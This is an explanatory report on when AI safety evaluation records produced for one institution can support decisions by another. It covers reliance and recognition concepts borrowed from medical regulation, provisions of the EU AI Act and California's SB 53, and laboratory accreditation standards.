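# Reusing AI safety evaluation records across institutions without legal equivalence

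## What an AI evaluation record is and why a second institution might want it

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Some evaluations put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the right answers. In others, testers try to bypass a model's safeguards (red-teaming), or measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it (a human uplift study). Developers test their own models, and outside firms and government institutes also run these tests. An evaluation record is a structured file or report of such a test that states who the evaluators were, which system they tested, how and under which settings they tested it, and what they found.

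Evaluators usually write for one reader, such as the developer that hired them or the government that employs them. But the same evidence may also be relevant to a decision by another organisation, such as a regulator in a different country or a ministry that wants to buy the system. The organisation that ran the evaluation and issued the record is its producer. An organisation that uses someone else's record to make its own decision is a relying institution.

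### What an evaluation leaves behind

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, describes the usual order of work. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links the government AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators first decide why they are testing. They then define the construct, which is the ability or behaviour they want to measure, and pick a benchmark, a ready-made set of tasks with a scoring rule. Next they set the protocol, which specifies which tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to mark its output. They run the test after these steps are complete.

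The run produces logs of prompts and answers, a score for each task and an overall score. Someone then has to say what the overall score means, for instance that the model would give a novice little help in making a pathogen. That written judgement is distinct from the logs, and the NAAIMES guide leaves such interpretation out of its scope. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating AI agents, also distinguishes recording what a system did from judging whether it was acceptable.

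A bare score omits most of this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, which has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds questions to a model and marks the answers. It can also be unclear whether a higher score is better, since 0.31 is a good result on a toxicity measure but a poor one on a coding test. A narrative report, such as the "system card" that a developer publishes with a new model, gives more context, but its writers choose the order and level of detail, and readers easily overlook what they left out. A structured record has fixed fields for who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the meaning of the metric, and sometimes every prompt and answer. Omissions are easier to find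 because they appear as empty fields, but the format does not make the entries true.

Not every reader gets the same record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, includes criteria for whether a developer's report gives details such as the number of test items, an example item with the model's response, and human scores for comparison. Because some details could help an attacker, the standard recommends that developers leave these out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement then goes into the report. A relying institution may therefore have the public version but not the details it needs to answer its own question.

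### The institutions and their decisions

A good many organisations stand between a developer's first test and a public decision about the system.

| Institution | Its part | The decision it has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model | Whether to release it, and with which safeguards |
| Outside evaluator | Tests the model for a client or on its own account | What the results entitle it to claim |
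| Government AI institute | Tests models on behalf of a government | What to tell the developer and its own government about the risks |
| Accredited laboratory | Runs named tests for which an authority has confirmed its competence | Whether the result is sound for the item it tested |
| Certification body | Compares a product or organisation with stated requirements | Whether to issue, refuse or withdraw a certificate |
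| Auditor | Examines an organisation's claims, records and practices | Whether the claims are true and the practices meet the standard |
| Procuring agency | Buys systems for public use | Whether to buy, for which use and on what conditions |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | Whether the provider has met its duties, and what to order if not |

The same evaluation result has very different consequences at different institutions. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's 2024 safety policy tied a model's safeguards to its performance in evaluations, so a test result changed what the company itself had to do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government institute, works by consent. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists its voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft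 and xAI. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office can use the EU AI Act to demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the market and impose fines.

An audit is broader than a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give others assurance. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An auditor can examine someone else's evaluation record as part of an audit.

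### Conformity assessment and accreditation

Laboratories and certification bodies belong to a system that developed around product safety and trade, long before AI. Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists testing, inspection, certification and the supplier's own declaration among the forms of assessment. It also classifies assessors by their stake in the outcome. The first party is the supplier, the second party is the buyer, and a third party is independent of both. Governments have a separate role where a regulation sets the requirement. In AI, a developer's test of its own model is a first-party evaluation, and an independent organisation's test is a third-party one.

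A buyer who cannot judge a test usually cannot judge the laboratory either, so an accreditation body examines laboratories and certifiers and confirms that they are competent to perform specified tasks. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), accreditation bodies themselves follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and may undergo review by their peers. These checks give readers some reason to trust a test report even if they don't know the people who wrote it.

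Accreditation for AI is incomplete. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that UKAS, the national accreditation service, was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A regulator would learn little from such a certificate about what a particular model did under test. Individuals could be certified as competent in AI assurance (measuring and vouching for AI systems), but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued these certifications. The government judged the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation and chose to build up a profession first. A consortium began that work in June 2026, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists a code of ethics and a skills framework among the consortium's first-year tasks.

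### Why reuse is attractive

Reuse means considering an existing record as evidence, with no duty to accept it or its conclusion. Giving another body's assessment significant weight, or accepting its decision outright, is a stronger commitment. The most obvious reason to reuse a record is to save money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Running nine models through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, most of it for use of the model and $1,320 for marking. One run is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, and running the leaderboard eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

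Several organisations often pay these bills for much the same information. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each paying for runs that cover overlapping models and benchmarks, because hardly any of the detailed output from earlier runs is available to the next team. The article recommends a shared format that its own coalition develops, and its forecast of the savings is an untested estimate. The duplicated spending is real, however. Batzner and colleagues, who built the format, estimate that repeating only the runs in their public repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

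Skilled people are scarce too. The UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to find staff who combine expertise in machine learning, law and governance, and *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. Few purchasing departments could assemble a team to test a frontier model (one at or near the state of the art). Brundage and colleagues expect credible shared assessments to spare companies and agencies from having to do this testing themselves.

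A second institution might also want the record because it lacks the access needed to repeat the evaluation, and money alone may not secure that access. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, Brundage and colleagues observe, and when developers do give more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. If an evaluator tested an unreleased version, or a model with its safeguards switched off, a second institution may have only the record to rely on. The same sensitivities limit what a producer can put in the record, so the records most useful to a second institution are often the hardest for it to check. In an article summarised by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and successful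 attacks on safeguards.

### Why reuse is risky

A record contains evidence on the question its producer asked, which may differ from the relying institution's question. NAAIMES stresses that an evaluation's purpose shapes every later choice, from the benchmark to the scoring. For example, evaluators who want to see how a specific prompt works across several models keep the prompts and settings constant. To find the most a model could do, perhaps in the hands of a determined attacker, evaluators instead adjust the prompts over successive runs until the model performs at its best, which is called capability elicitation. A regulator would be wrong to treat a low score from the first kind of test as the limit of the model's ability, even if the record is accurate.

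Meta tested how readily Llama 3 complied with requests for harmful content. Paskov and colleagues object that the tests did not account for someone removing the model's safeguards, which can be done cheaply by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). Meta's result may be close to what a company needs if it wants to put the unmodified model behind a customer-service page, but it is of very little use to a government worried about what people could do with a downloadable copy.

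Two institutions that share a broad concern may need different details. Participants in the pilots and interviews behind *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) said that assurance questions need tailoring to the organisation, people's roles and the stage of the system's life. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation Cards* that the consequences of missing context fall on those who use the results for deployment or regulation, not on the evaluators who left it out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers commission outside assessments to confirm their own findings, add an independent method or fill a gap in expertise. A test that serves those purposes may not cover everything a regulator has to establish.

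Records also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) is about when an existing record can still be used for a new version.

### Evidence portability

Evidence portability is the degree to which a record made for one institution can support a decision at another. The word "portability" had a narrower sense in November 2024, when Paskov and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, proposed an EU taskforce to set standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the broadly capable models behind products such as chatbots. They named four qualities, or desiderata, that such evaluations should have:

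- Internal validity is the extent to which results are true of the test setting itself and do not stem from faults of method. If rewording a question changes a model's score substantially, the score may reflect the wording more than the model.
- External validity is the extent to which results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The objection to Meta's Llama 3 tests is of this kind.
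- Reproducibility is the ability to obtain consistent results again with the same data, code, methods and conditions.
- Portability is the ability of different parties to run and assess an evaluation consistently across institutions and computer hardware.

That last definition concerns whether another organisation can run the test. Paskov and colleagues had in mind software that would make one organisation's evaluation nearly "plug and play" for another, partly because the AI Act provides for three kinds of evaluator: the model's provider, the AI Office, and independent experts acting for the AI Office. A test can be portable in this sense even if its old results are of no use to anyone else, and an institution that can't run a test may still learn a good deal from the record of it. According to NAAIMES's summary, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate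 internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not portability.

By February 2026 Christoph had proposed that every model report to the AI Office carry a standard summary of the version tested, the evaluators' access, their elicitation methods, their statistical tests and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then compare the summary with its own threshold and decide whether it needed to run its own test. Christoph wrote that, at the time, regulators in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse a report prepared for the AI Office. The proposal gives no example of a regulator using such a summary.

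Mirto and colleagues, writing as engineers later in 2026, use the full phrase "evidence portability" and list it among the open challenges of their field. They argue that even well-made assurance evidence may not transfer across domains, jurisdictions or procurement settings, because authorities interpret acceptable risk, traceability and accountability differently and benchmarks change faster than the norms for evaluating them can settle. They expect a solution to need coordination between standards bodies and governance institutions as well as better engineering. They label this part of the survey as interpretation that does not follow from the counts of the 262 papers, and it reports no attempt to carry a record from one institution to another.

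Christoph's summary would share only the information and leave each regulator's threshold unchanged. That could work for the logs and settings, which a second institution can compare with its own threshold, but a verdict of "acceptable" depends on the producer's threshold. Governments can address this by agreement. ISO's *conformity assessment* describes arrangements under which countries formally recognise the results of each other's testing and certification. The open question is whether a structured evaluation record made for one institution can support a decision at another when no law or treaty makes the two institutions' decisions equivalent.

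## How reuse, reliance, recognition and legal equivalence differ

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have used each other's work for decades. In 1969, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a scheme for certifying medicines in international trade, according to an early draft of its guidance, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020). This practice led to a vocabulary that distinguishes using another body's evidence from accepting its decision. The vocabulary has no official standing in AI regulation, but AI regulators face much the same choice.

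### Reliance and recognition in medical regulation

Under the definitions WHO (2021) adopted, reliance means that a regulator gives "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or "trusted institution" in reaching its own decision. The relying regulator remains independent and accountable for that decision. Recognition means accepting the other body's decision without needing further assessment. WHO says a regulator should recognise a decision only on evidence that the requirements behind it are sufficient to meet the regulator's own, and that recognition usually needs binding legal provisions.

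The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) restated both definitions almost word for word in its February 2026 *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs*. It also stated that the trusted institution can be a conformity assessment body, which matters for AI because many evaluators are not regulators. WHO expects each regulator to choose the authorities it relies on and to publish the list with its criteria, so an evaluator does not become a trusted institution just by publishing results. The WHO and IMDRF documents address regulators, so they apply to certification bodies and procuring agencies only by analogy.

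IMDRF describes three types of reliance:

- In work-sharing, several regulators carry out a task together. One example is a programme in which a single audit of a device manufacturer serves several countries.
- In an abridged review, a regulator does part of the usual review and relies on an earlier assessment for the rest. It can concentrate on requirements unique to its own market and on points that need confirmation. Singapore offers such a route for devices that certain foreign regulators have already approved.
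- In recognition, a regulator accepts another authority's decision with little or no review.

Partners who plan a test together can agree beforehand on the question it should answer, but an institution that receives a finished AI evaluation record can no longer influence that choice. Its position is closest to that of a regulator doing an abridged review.

Convergence is a voluntary process in which countries' requirements become more alike over time, and harmonisation makes technical requirements uniform. Both make reliance easier, but IMDRF notes that regulators can run reliance programmes without either, and that convergence does not commit anyone to accepting another body's decisions. If regulators in Brussels and Tokyo adopted the common summary that Christoph proposes for model reports, their requirements would converge, but neither would have agreed to rely on the other's reports.

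WHO also uses the phrase "equivalence of regulatory systems", which is easy to confuse with legal equivalence. It means two systems are very similar, as shown by evidence such as common standards, joint activities and experience with each other's assessments. Regulators usually must show this similarity before they can make a mutual recognition agreement, and WHO warns that such agreements take considerable time and resources. Until they have one, even very similar systems may have no legal link.

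### A ladder of commitment

The four practices range from reuse, which means reading a record as evidence, to legal equivalence, a legal rule under which meeting one regime's requirement counts as meeting another's. Reliance and recognition fall between them and follow WHO's definitions.

| Rung | Who decides | Who answers for an error | May the institution refuse the record? | Legal basis needed |
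|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The relying institution, after its own review | The relying institution | Yes | Lawful access to the record and a general power to consider evidence |
| Reliance | The relying institution, giving the other body's assessment significant weight | The relying institution | Yes, and it can ask for more evidence | No express provision, provided the law does not forbid it |
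| Recognition | The other body decides the substance, and the relying institution accepts the result | The relying institution for accepting the decision, and the other body for its own work | Only as far as the rule or agreement allows | Usually a binding provision, either one-sided or mutual |
| Legal equivalence | A legislature or authorised agency, in advance and for a whole class of cases | The regulated company, if it fails to meet the substitute requirement | No, while the rule stands and its conditions hold | A statute, regulation or treaty |

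WHO's text suggests that responsibility stays with the authority that recognizes another body's decision, because it treats recognition as a special form of reliance and holds the relying authority accountable even when it relies on others' decisions. National law determines whether an injured person could also sue the body that made the original decision.

WHO considers that an authority may adopt reliance even where regulations do not mention it, by interpreting the existing rules, as long as the law does not preclude it. However, IMDRF warns that a regulator's legal framework may restrict it to information that it has received and reviewed itself, or require it to make the final decision. A strict rule of the first kind could rule out even reliance.

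Recognition needs a firmer legal basis, though not necessarily a treaty. Australia's medical device regulator recognises decisions by foreign authorities identified in Australian law. A country can do this without asking for anything in return.

An institution can also recognise some parts of a file and only rely on others. IMDRF describes a regulator whose law allowed it to recognise other regulators' audit results but not their decisions on a device's technical documentation. It recognised the audits, relied on the documentation reviews to shorten its own, and began work on changing the law. Similarly, a regulator could accept an accredited laboratory's statement that an AI evaluation ran under certain settings, but judge for itself whether the resulting score was acceptable.

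Reliance can involve more or less work. At a minimum, according to WHO, the relying authority verifies that the product is the same as the one the first authority assessed. A more cautious authority also confirms that the first assessment applies in its own country, where patients, diseases or climate may differ. It can also review some of the underlying data. For an AI system, verifying that the product is the same would mean checking the model version and its safeguards, and confirming that the assessment applies would mean checking the intended use, the users and their languages.

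### Third-country assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as biometric identification systems and AI safety components in medical devices. The Act defines conformity assessment narrowly, as demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*). Where the Act requires an outside assessor, it must be a notified body, which is a conformity assessment body that a national authority has designated for the task. An evaluation of some other safety question may be excellent evidence, but it isn't a conformity assessment under the Act.

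As of December 2026, the Act's assessment procedure is in force, but the requirements that assessors would apply are not. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. It did not postpone the articles on assessment, of which Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025 and Articles 40 to 43 since 2 August 2026.

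According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, an assessment body outside the EU may be authorised to do a notified body's work. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Even then, the article permits authorisation but doesn't require it. The article covers the work that a body may carry out, so it doesn't convert a report that a foreign laboratory has already written into an EU certificate.

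The Act's drafters wanted conformity assessment results to be recognised across borders. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) that calls it adequate to facilitate mutual recognition of these results, in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments. The drafters chose to do this through agreements between governments. Without such an agreement, a provider can still put a foreign laboratory's report in its file, but the report has only the weight that the notified body gives it.

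### Presumptions and equivalence inside the EU

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The European standards organisations write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. A test record can help a provider prove that it followed the standard. But the presumption depends on following the standard, so a record of the same quality made against a developer's own benchmark does not trigger it.

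The July 2026 amendments required the Commission to request standards that would serve both the AI Act and EU product law. One stated aim was to avoid duplicated testing and documentation. Harmonisation here is a way to make later reuse easier.

Article 42 of the AI Act now contains a clear case of legal equivalence. Some high-risk AI systems also fall under the EU's 2024 regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products. If such a system meets that regulation's conditions, the AI Act treats it as meeting the Act's own cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the EU declaration of conformity covers them. A document made for one law thus helps meet a requirement of another, because legislators wrote the link into both laws. This equivalence applies only to cybersecurity.

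A new paragraph in Article 2 allows a broader form of equivalence. For AI in certain regulated products, the EU may limit specific AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. Companies and assessors cannot make that judgment themselves. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt legal acts that name the systems, the duties, the conditions and the extent of the relief. EU lawmakers required this formality even between two of their own laws, so they are unlikely to accept an informal claim that a foreign evaluation regime is equivalent.

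Article 43 also reduces duplication for AI in many regulated products. The provider follows the product's existing assessment procedure, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. Bodies already designated under product law can assess the AI part too, if the authority that designated them checked certain requirements at the time. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and authorities may use the documents and certificates from the earlier designation to "support and expedite" the new one. This gives authorities an express legal basis for reusing evidence about the assessor's competence. The manufacturer still needs an assessment of its own system.

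### When a notified body must run its own tests

Annex VII of the Act sets out the main procedure involving a notified body. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, explains that providers of biometric systems must use it when no relevant harmonised standards or common specifications are available. The text on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes two examinations, one of the provider's quality management system and one of the technical documentation for the AI system. The second is where evaluation records matter most, and it goes roughly as follows:

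1. The provider submits the documentation and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. The notified body examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data that the provider used for training, validation and testing.
3. It may ask the provider for further evidence or further tests.
4. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate".
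5. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate if the system conforms, and otherwise refuses one and gives detailed reasons.

The procedure therefore starts from a first-party record, and the notified body retests only if that record does not satisfy it. Annex VII gives no score or checklist for making that decision, and no separate rule for tests by a government institute or an independent evaluator. A provider could submit a record of such tests as further evidence, and a good one might well make a retest unnecessary. But the notified body would have to judge that for itself, and nothing in the annex obliges it to accept the record.

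The notified body that issued the certificate must assess later changes that could affect compliance and decide whether they require a new conformity assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may run additional tests.

### Matching evidence to legal provisions

Most of the evaluations that have drawn public attention are of general-purpose models, which notified bodies do not certify. The AI Office supervises the providers of these models for the Commission. A provider may rely on a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the European Union states in the 2026 regulation that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. An evaluation made under the Code of Practice can help a provider show that it has met its duties, but the AI Office can still disagree.

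The legal effect of a document thus depends a great deal on the provision under which someone presents it.

| Evidence | Provision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own test results | Annex VII | The notified body examines them, and must test the system itself if they do not satisfy it |
| Results showing that a system follows a harmonised standard | Article 40 | They support a presumption that the system meets the requirements the standard covers |
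| A declaration of conformity under the EU's cybersecurity regulation | Article 42 | The system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the declaration covers them |
| A report by an assessment body outside the EU | Article 39 | It is evidence only, unless an agreement exists and the body has authorisation |
| An evaluation made under a code of practice | Article 56 | It helps to show compliance, without a presumption |
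| A data protection impact assessment | Article 27 | An organisation using the system may cite or copy relevant parts in its fundamental rights assessment |

Someone still has to connect the contents of a record to each requirement. A red-teaming report may bear on cybersecurity but contain nothing about the quality of the training data, and a benchmark score may not correspond to any requirement. A forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, should help because, according to VDE, it will set out the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act. A producer who knew these types in advance could label the parts of a record accordingly, although the notified body would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

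### Federal rules in California's SB 53

California took a different approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the law as requiring certain developers of large frontier models to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, be more open about how they assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. Their reports must also describe the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This makes outside evaluations more visible, but an evaluator's approval does not count as compliance under that requirement.

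The law does allow federal rules to stand in for one of its duties, the reporting of critical safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the section, which provides for substitution in these steps:

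1. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the Office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.
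4. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. The developer can also withdraw its declaration.

This is legal equivalence, the top rung of the ladder, and California can grant it without any agreement with the federal government. It covers only the section on incident reporting, so a developer that followed a designated federal rule would still have to make the other disclosures the law requires. The Office can designate rules but not individual records, so a federal institute's favourable evaluation of a model would not fulfil any duty under this section.

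Guidance is usually voluntary, but a developer that chose a designated guidance document as its way to comply would break California law if it then did not follow the document.

The section also provides for information sharing, the weakest of these arrangements. The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the federal government, which can decide how to use them. But the sharing clause does not mention the confidential summaries that large developers submit about catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Those summaries are probably the closest thing to an evaluation record that the Office receives under this section.

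### What a record can do without equivalence

Much of an assessor's daily work does not require legal equivalence, as one might conclude from the medical guidance. Suppose a company wants to sell a face-recognition system in the EU under the Annex VII procedure, and a government institute in a country with no agreement with the EU has already tested how well the system resists attacks. The notified body can read the institute's record and learn of weaknesses it would not have thought to look for. If it trusts the institute and confirms that the institute tested the same system, it may decide not to repeat the attacks and instead spend the time on something the institute left out, such as how well the system recognises people of different ages.

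But the institute cannot issue the EU certificate. The company cannot present the record as proof that it has met its legal duties, and the notified body still has to reach a conclusion on every requirement. If the notified body refuses the certificate, the company cannot use the favourable foreign record to enter the market, because only a legal rule could give the record that effect.

Even informal uses may require legal arrangements, especially for confidential material. IMDRF advises regulators to use public information first. If they need non-public details, they may have to make an agreement to share them and ask the manufacturer for permission. Public AI reports often omit sensitive details, so two institutions may well need an agreement to share a full record even if they don't need one to rely on it.

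An institution that sets its own requirements has more freedom over which reports it accepts. A private buyer can decide to accept a certain kind of report, and a public buyer can often do the same within procurement law. Institutions do not have this freedom where a statute prescribes who must carry out the assessment.

### Is heavy reliance recognition in practice?

The line between reliance and recognition can look like a formality, as in one of IMDRF's own examples. A regulator wants to accept another regulator's decisions on new devices with no further review, but its law requires it to issue the final decision itself. So it designs a process that "heavily incorporates" the other regulator's decisions and then issues its own. IMDRF presents this as a success because the regulator saves effort and obeys the law. But if the second decision always matches the first, a manufacturer would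 notice little difference from recognition.

Reliance and recognition still differ legally, and the difference matters most when something goes wrong. A regulator bound by a recognition rule can depart from it only through the exceptions the rule provides. A regulator that relies on another's work has to justify the decision as its own, but it can ask for more information, limit the approved use or refuse in a single case without first changing a rule or leaving an agreement. If new evidence shows that the original test was flawed, it can stop relying on that test at once.

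Recognition can also be less complete than its definition suggests. Australia's regulator may audit some applications made through its recognition route, and the devices must still meet Australian requirements. In practice, then, limited recognition can look much like extensive reliance.

The legal difference matters in practice only if the relying institution uses its powers. An agency with nobody who can interpret an AI evaluation has little basis for refusing one, even if the law allows it to. WHO therefore insists that relying authorities keep enough expertise to make critical decisions. It also encourages them to measure the effects of reliance, but the measures it suggests cover costs, speed and the redirection of resources. A better test of independence would be how often the authority asked for more evidence, narrowed a decision or reached a different one. An authority that never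 did any of these things over many varied cases would in effect be practising recognition rather than reliance.

Heavy reliance also becomes riskier when institutions rely on one another in a chain. The WHO's 2020 draft guidance said that an authority should not rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. The final guidance recommends using the original assessment but accepts that an authority may sometimes rely on a decision that another authority reached by reliance. A single flawed AI evaluation could therefore support several official decisions, which would look like independent confirmation to anyone who had not traced them back to the original record.

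## How laboratories, certification bodies and auditors handle other people's test reports

A test report often reaches someone who did not order the test. For example, a manufacturer may pay a laboratory to test a kettle and then send the report to a certification body in another country. Laboratories, product certifiers, financial auditors and computer security evaluators have rules about what an incoming report must contain, what the recipient checks and which work it repeats. These rules are more specific than the medical guidance on reliance, which leaves most of the details to each regulator.

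### What an accredited test report contains

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments. NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) sets out the required contents of a report, which include:

- the laboratory and the customer, and the place of measurement if the laboratory worked elsewhere
- a unique identifier and a clear indication of where the report ends
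- the method
- a description that identifies the item unambiguously, with its condition where necessary
- the dates of the work and of the report
- the results, with units where appropriate
- the person who authorised the report
- a statement that the results relate only to the items tested

A laboratory may omit some of this if it has a valid reason, but it can't omit the last statement. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addressed this in *42.1 Question on Reporting*, after a laboratory took the view that a product's serial number made the statement unnecessary. The association answered that all test reports need the statement, even if the customer agrees in writing to do without it. If a manufacturer changes the kettle's heating element after the test, the old report doesn't cover the new kettle.

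The standard also requires the laboratory to label information the customer supplied, to distinguish it from the laboratory's own findings. The laboratory must add a disclaimer if that information could affect the results. If the customer chose the sample, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. An outside AI evaluator may have to rely on the developer to say which model version is behind the interface. With the same kind of label, another reader would know that the evaluator had not confirmed the version.

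A pass or fail verdict needs more explanation than a measurement. The laboratory must document its decision rule, which determines how it reaches a verdict when a result is close to the limit. It must also consider the risk of a wrong verdict, unless the customer or the law has set the rule. A recipient with a stricter limit can ignore the verdict and still use the measurements. Only authorised staff may add opinions, and they must label each one and give its basis. If the laboratory amends the report, it must identify the change and refer to the original.

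A test report may not make clear which version of a method was used. European Accreditation's *40.3 Question on Requirements for test reports* raises the question of whether a report must give the method's date or revision, which the standard's list does not explicitly mention. The revision would matter a great deal for an AI benchmark, because its maintainers may correct questions or change the marking without changing the benchmark's name.

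The recipient also has to check that the laboratory is competent to run this particular test. Accreditation covers a defined scope, so accreditation for electrical safety testing doesn't extend to food testing. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for laboratory accreditation until the end of 2025. Its *Information for Regulators* directs authorities to online directories of accredited laboratories and their tests. ILAC also told regulators that they could evaluate the test data in an application for product approval without testing the product again. The laboratory is responsible for its measurements, but the regulator decides what they mean for the product.

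### What the global accreditation arrangement recognises

A regulator that receives a foreign report may know as little about the foreign accreditation body as about the laboratory. Accreditation bodies deal with this by evaluating one another. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run the worldwide arrangement for these evaluations. According to Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), the organization replaced ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certification bodies. ILAC and IAF's *The Global Accreditation System* counted almost 76,500 accredited laboratories in January 2023.

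The 2022 text of ILAC's arrangement, which Global ACI has absorbed into its own, explains how the system builds trust. An accreditation body that wants to join must show its peers that it follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. The evaluators also watch it assess laboratories. If it passes, it signs up for particular activities, and its peers re-evaluate it from time to time. Under ILAC (2022), each signatory then has to:

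- treat an accreditation by any other signatory as equivalent to its own
- accept, for its own purposes, reports from laboratories that other signatories have accredited
- recommend these reports to users in its own economy
- investigate complaints from other signatories about reports by the laboratories it has accredited

Signatories join the arrangement separately for each activity. The Czech Accreditation Institute's signature sheet for Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* (2026) dates the institute's recognition for testing to November 2000, for inspection to October 2012 and for producers of reference materials to April 2020. The sheet lists standards, not subjects, so an accreditation for AI testing under ISO/IEC 17025 would apparently fall under the existing entry for testing. Other signatories would then have to treat it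 as equivalent to their own, even if the peers who evaluated the accreditation body knew little about AI.

These duties bind accreditation bodies, not governments. The 2022 text states that the arrangement creates no binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law. By itself, it gives no recognition under any country's laws or regulations. ILAC's slogan, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", therefore describes a goal. A regulator can accept that a laboratory is competent and still ask for a different test. It can also accept the result but refuse the product, perhaps because its own limit is stricter.

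A regulator can give the arrangement legal force by writing it into its own rules. Global ACI offers a model clause that requires test results and certificates to come from bodies accredited by one of its signatories for the relevant standard and scope. The clause restricts who may issue the evidence but does not require a regulator to approve the product. Existing rules that refer to ILAC or IAF may remain in force while regulators update them, and Global ACI expects to phase out the old marks by about 2029.

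In the terms used for medical regulation, accreditation bodies recognise each other's decisions about laboratories. A regulator that uses those laboratories' test reports is only reusing or relying on evidence, unless its own law gives the reports greater effect.

### Certifying a product from earlier tests

Product certifiers work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Its clause 7.4.5 deals with a common situation in which a company applies for a certificate and already has test results. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2025), an accreditation body's checklist that closely follows the standard, shows how the certifier should proceed:

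1. It takes responsibility for the earlier results if it wants to rely on them.
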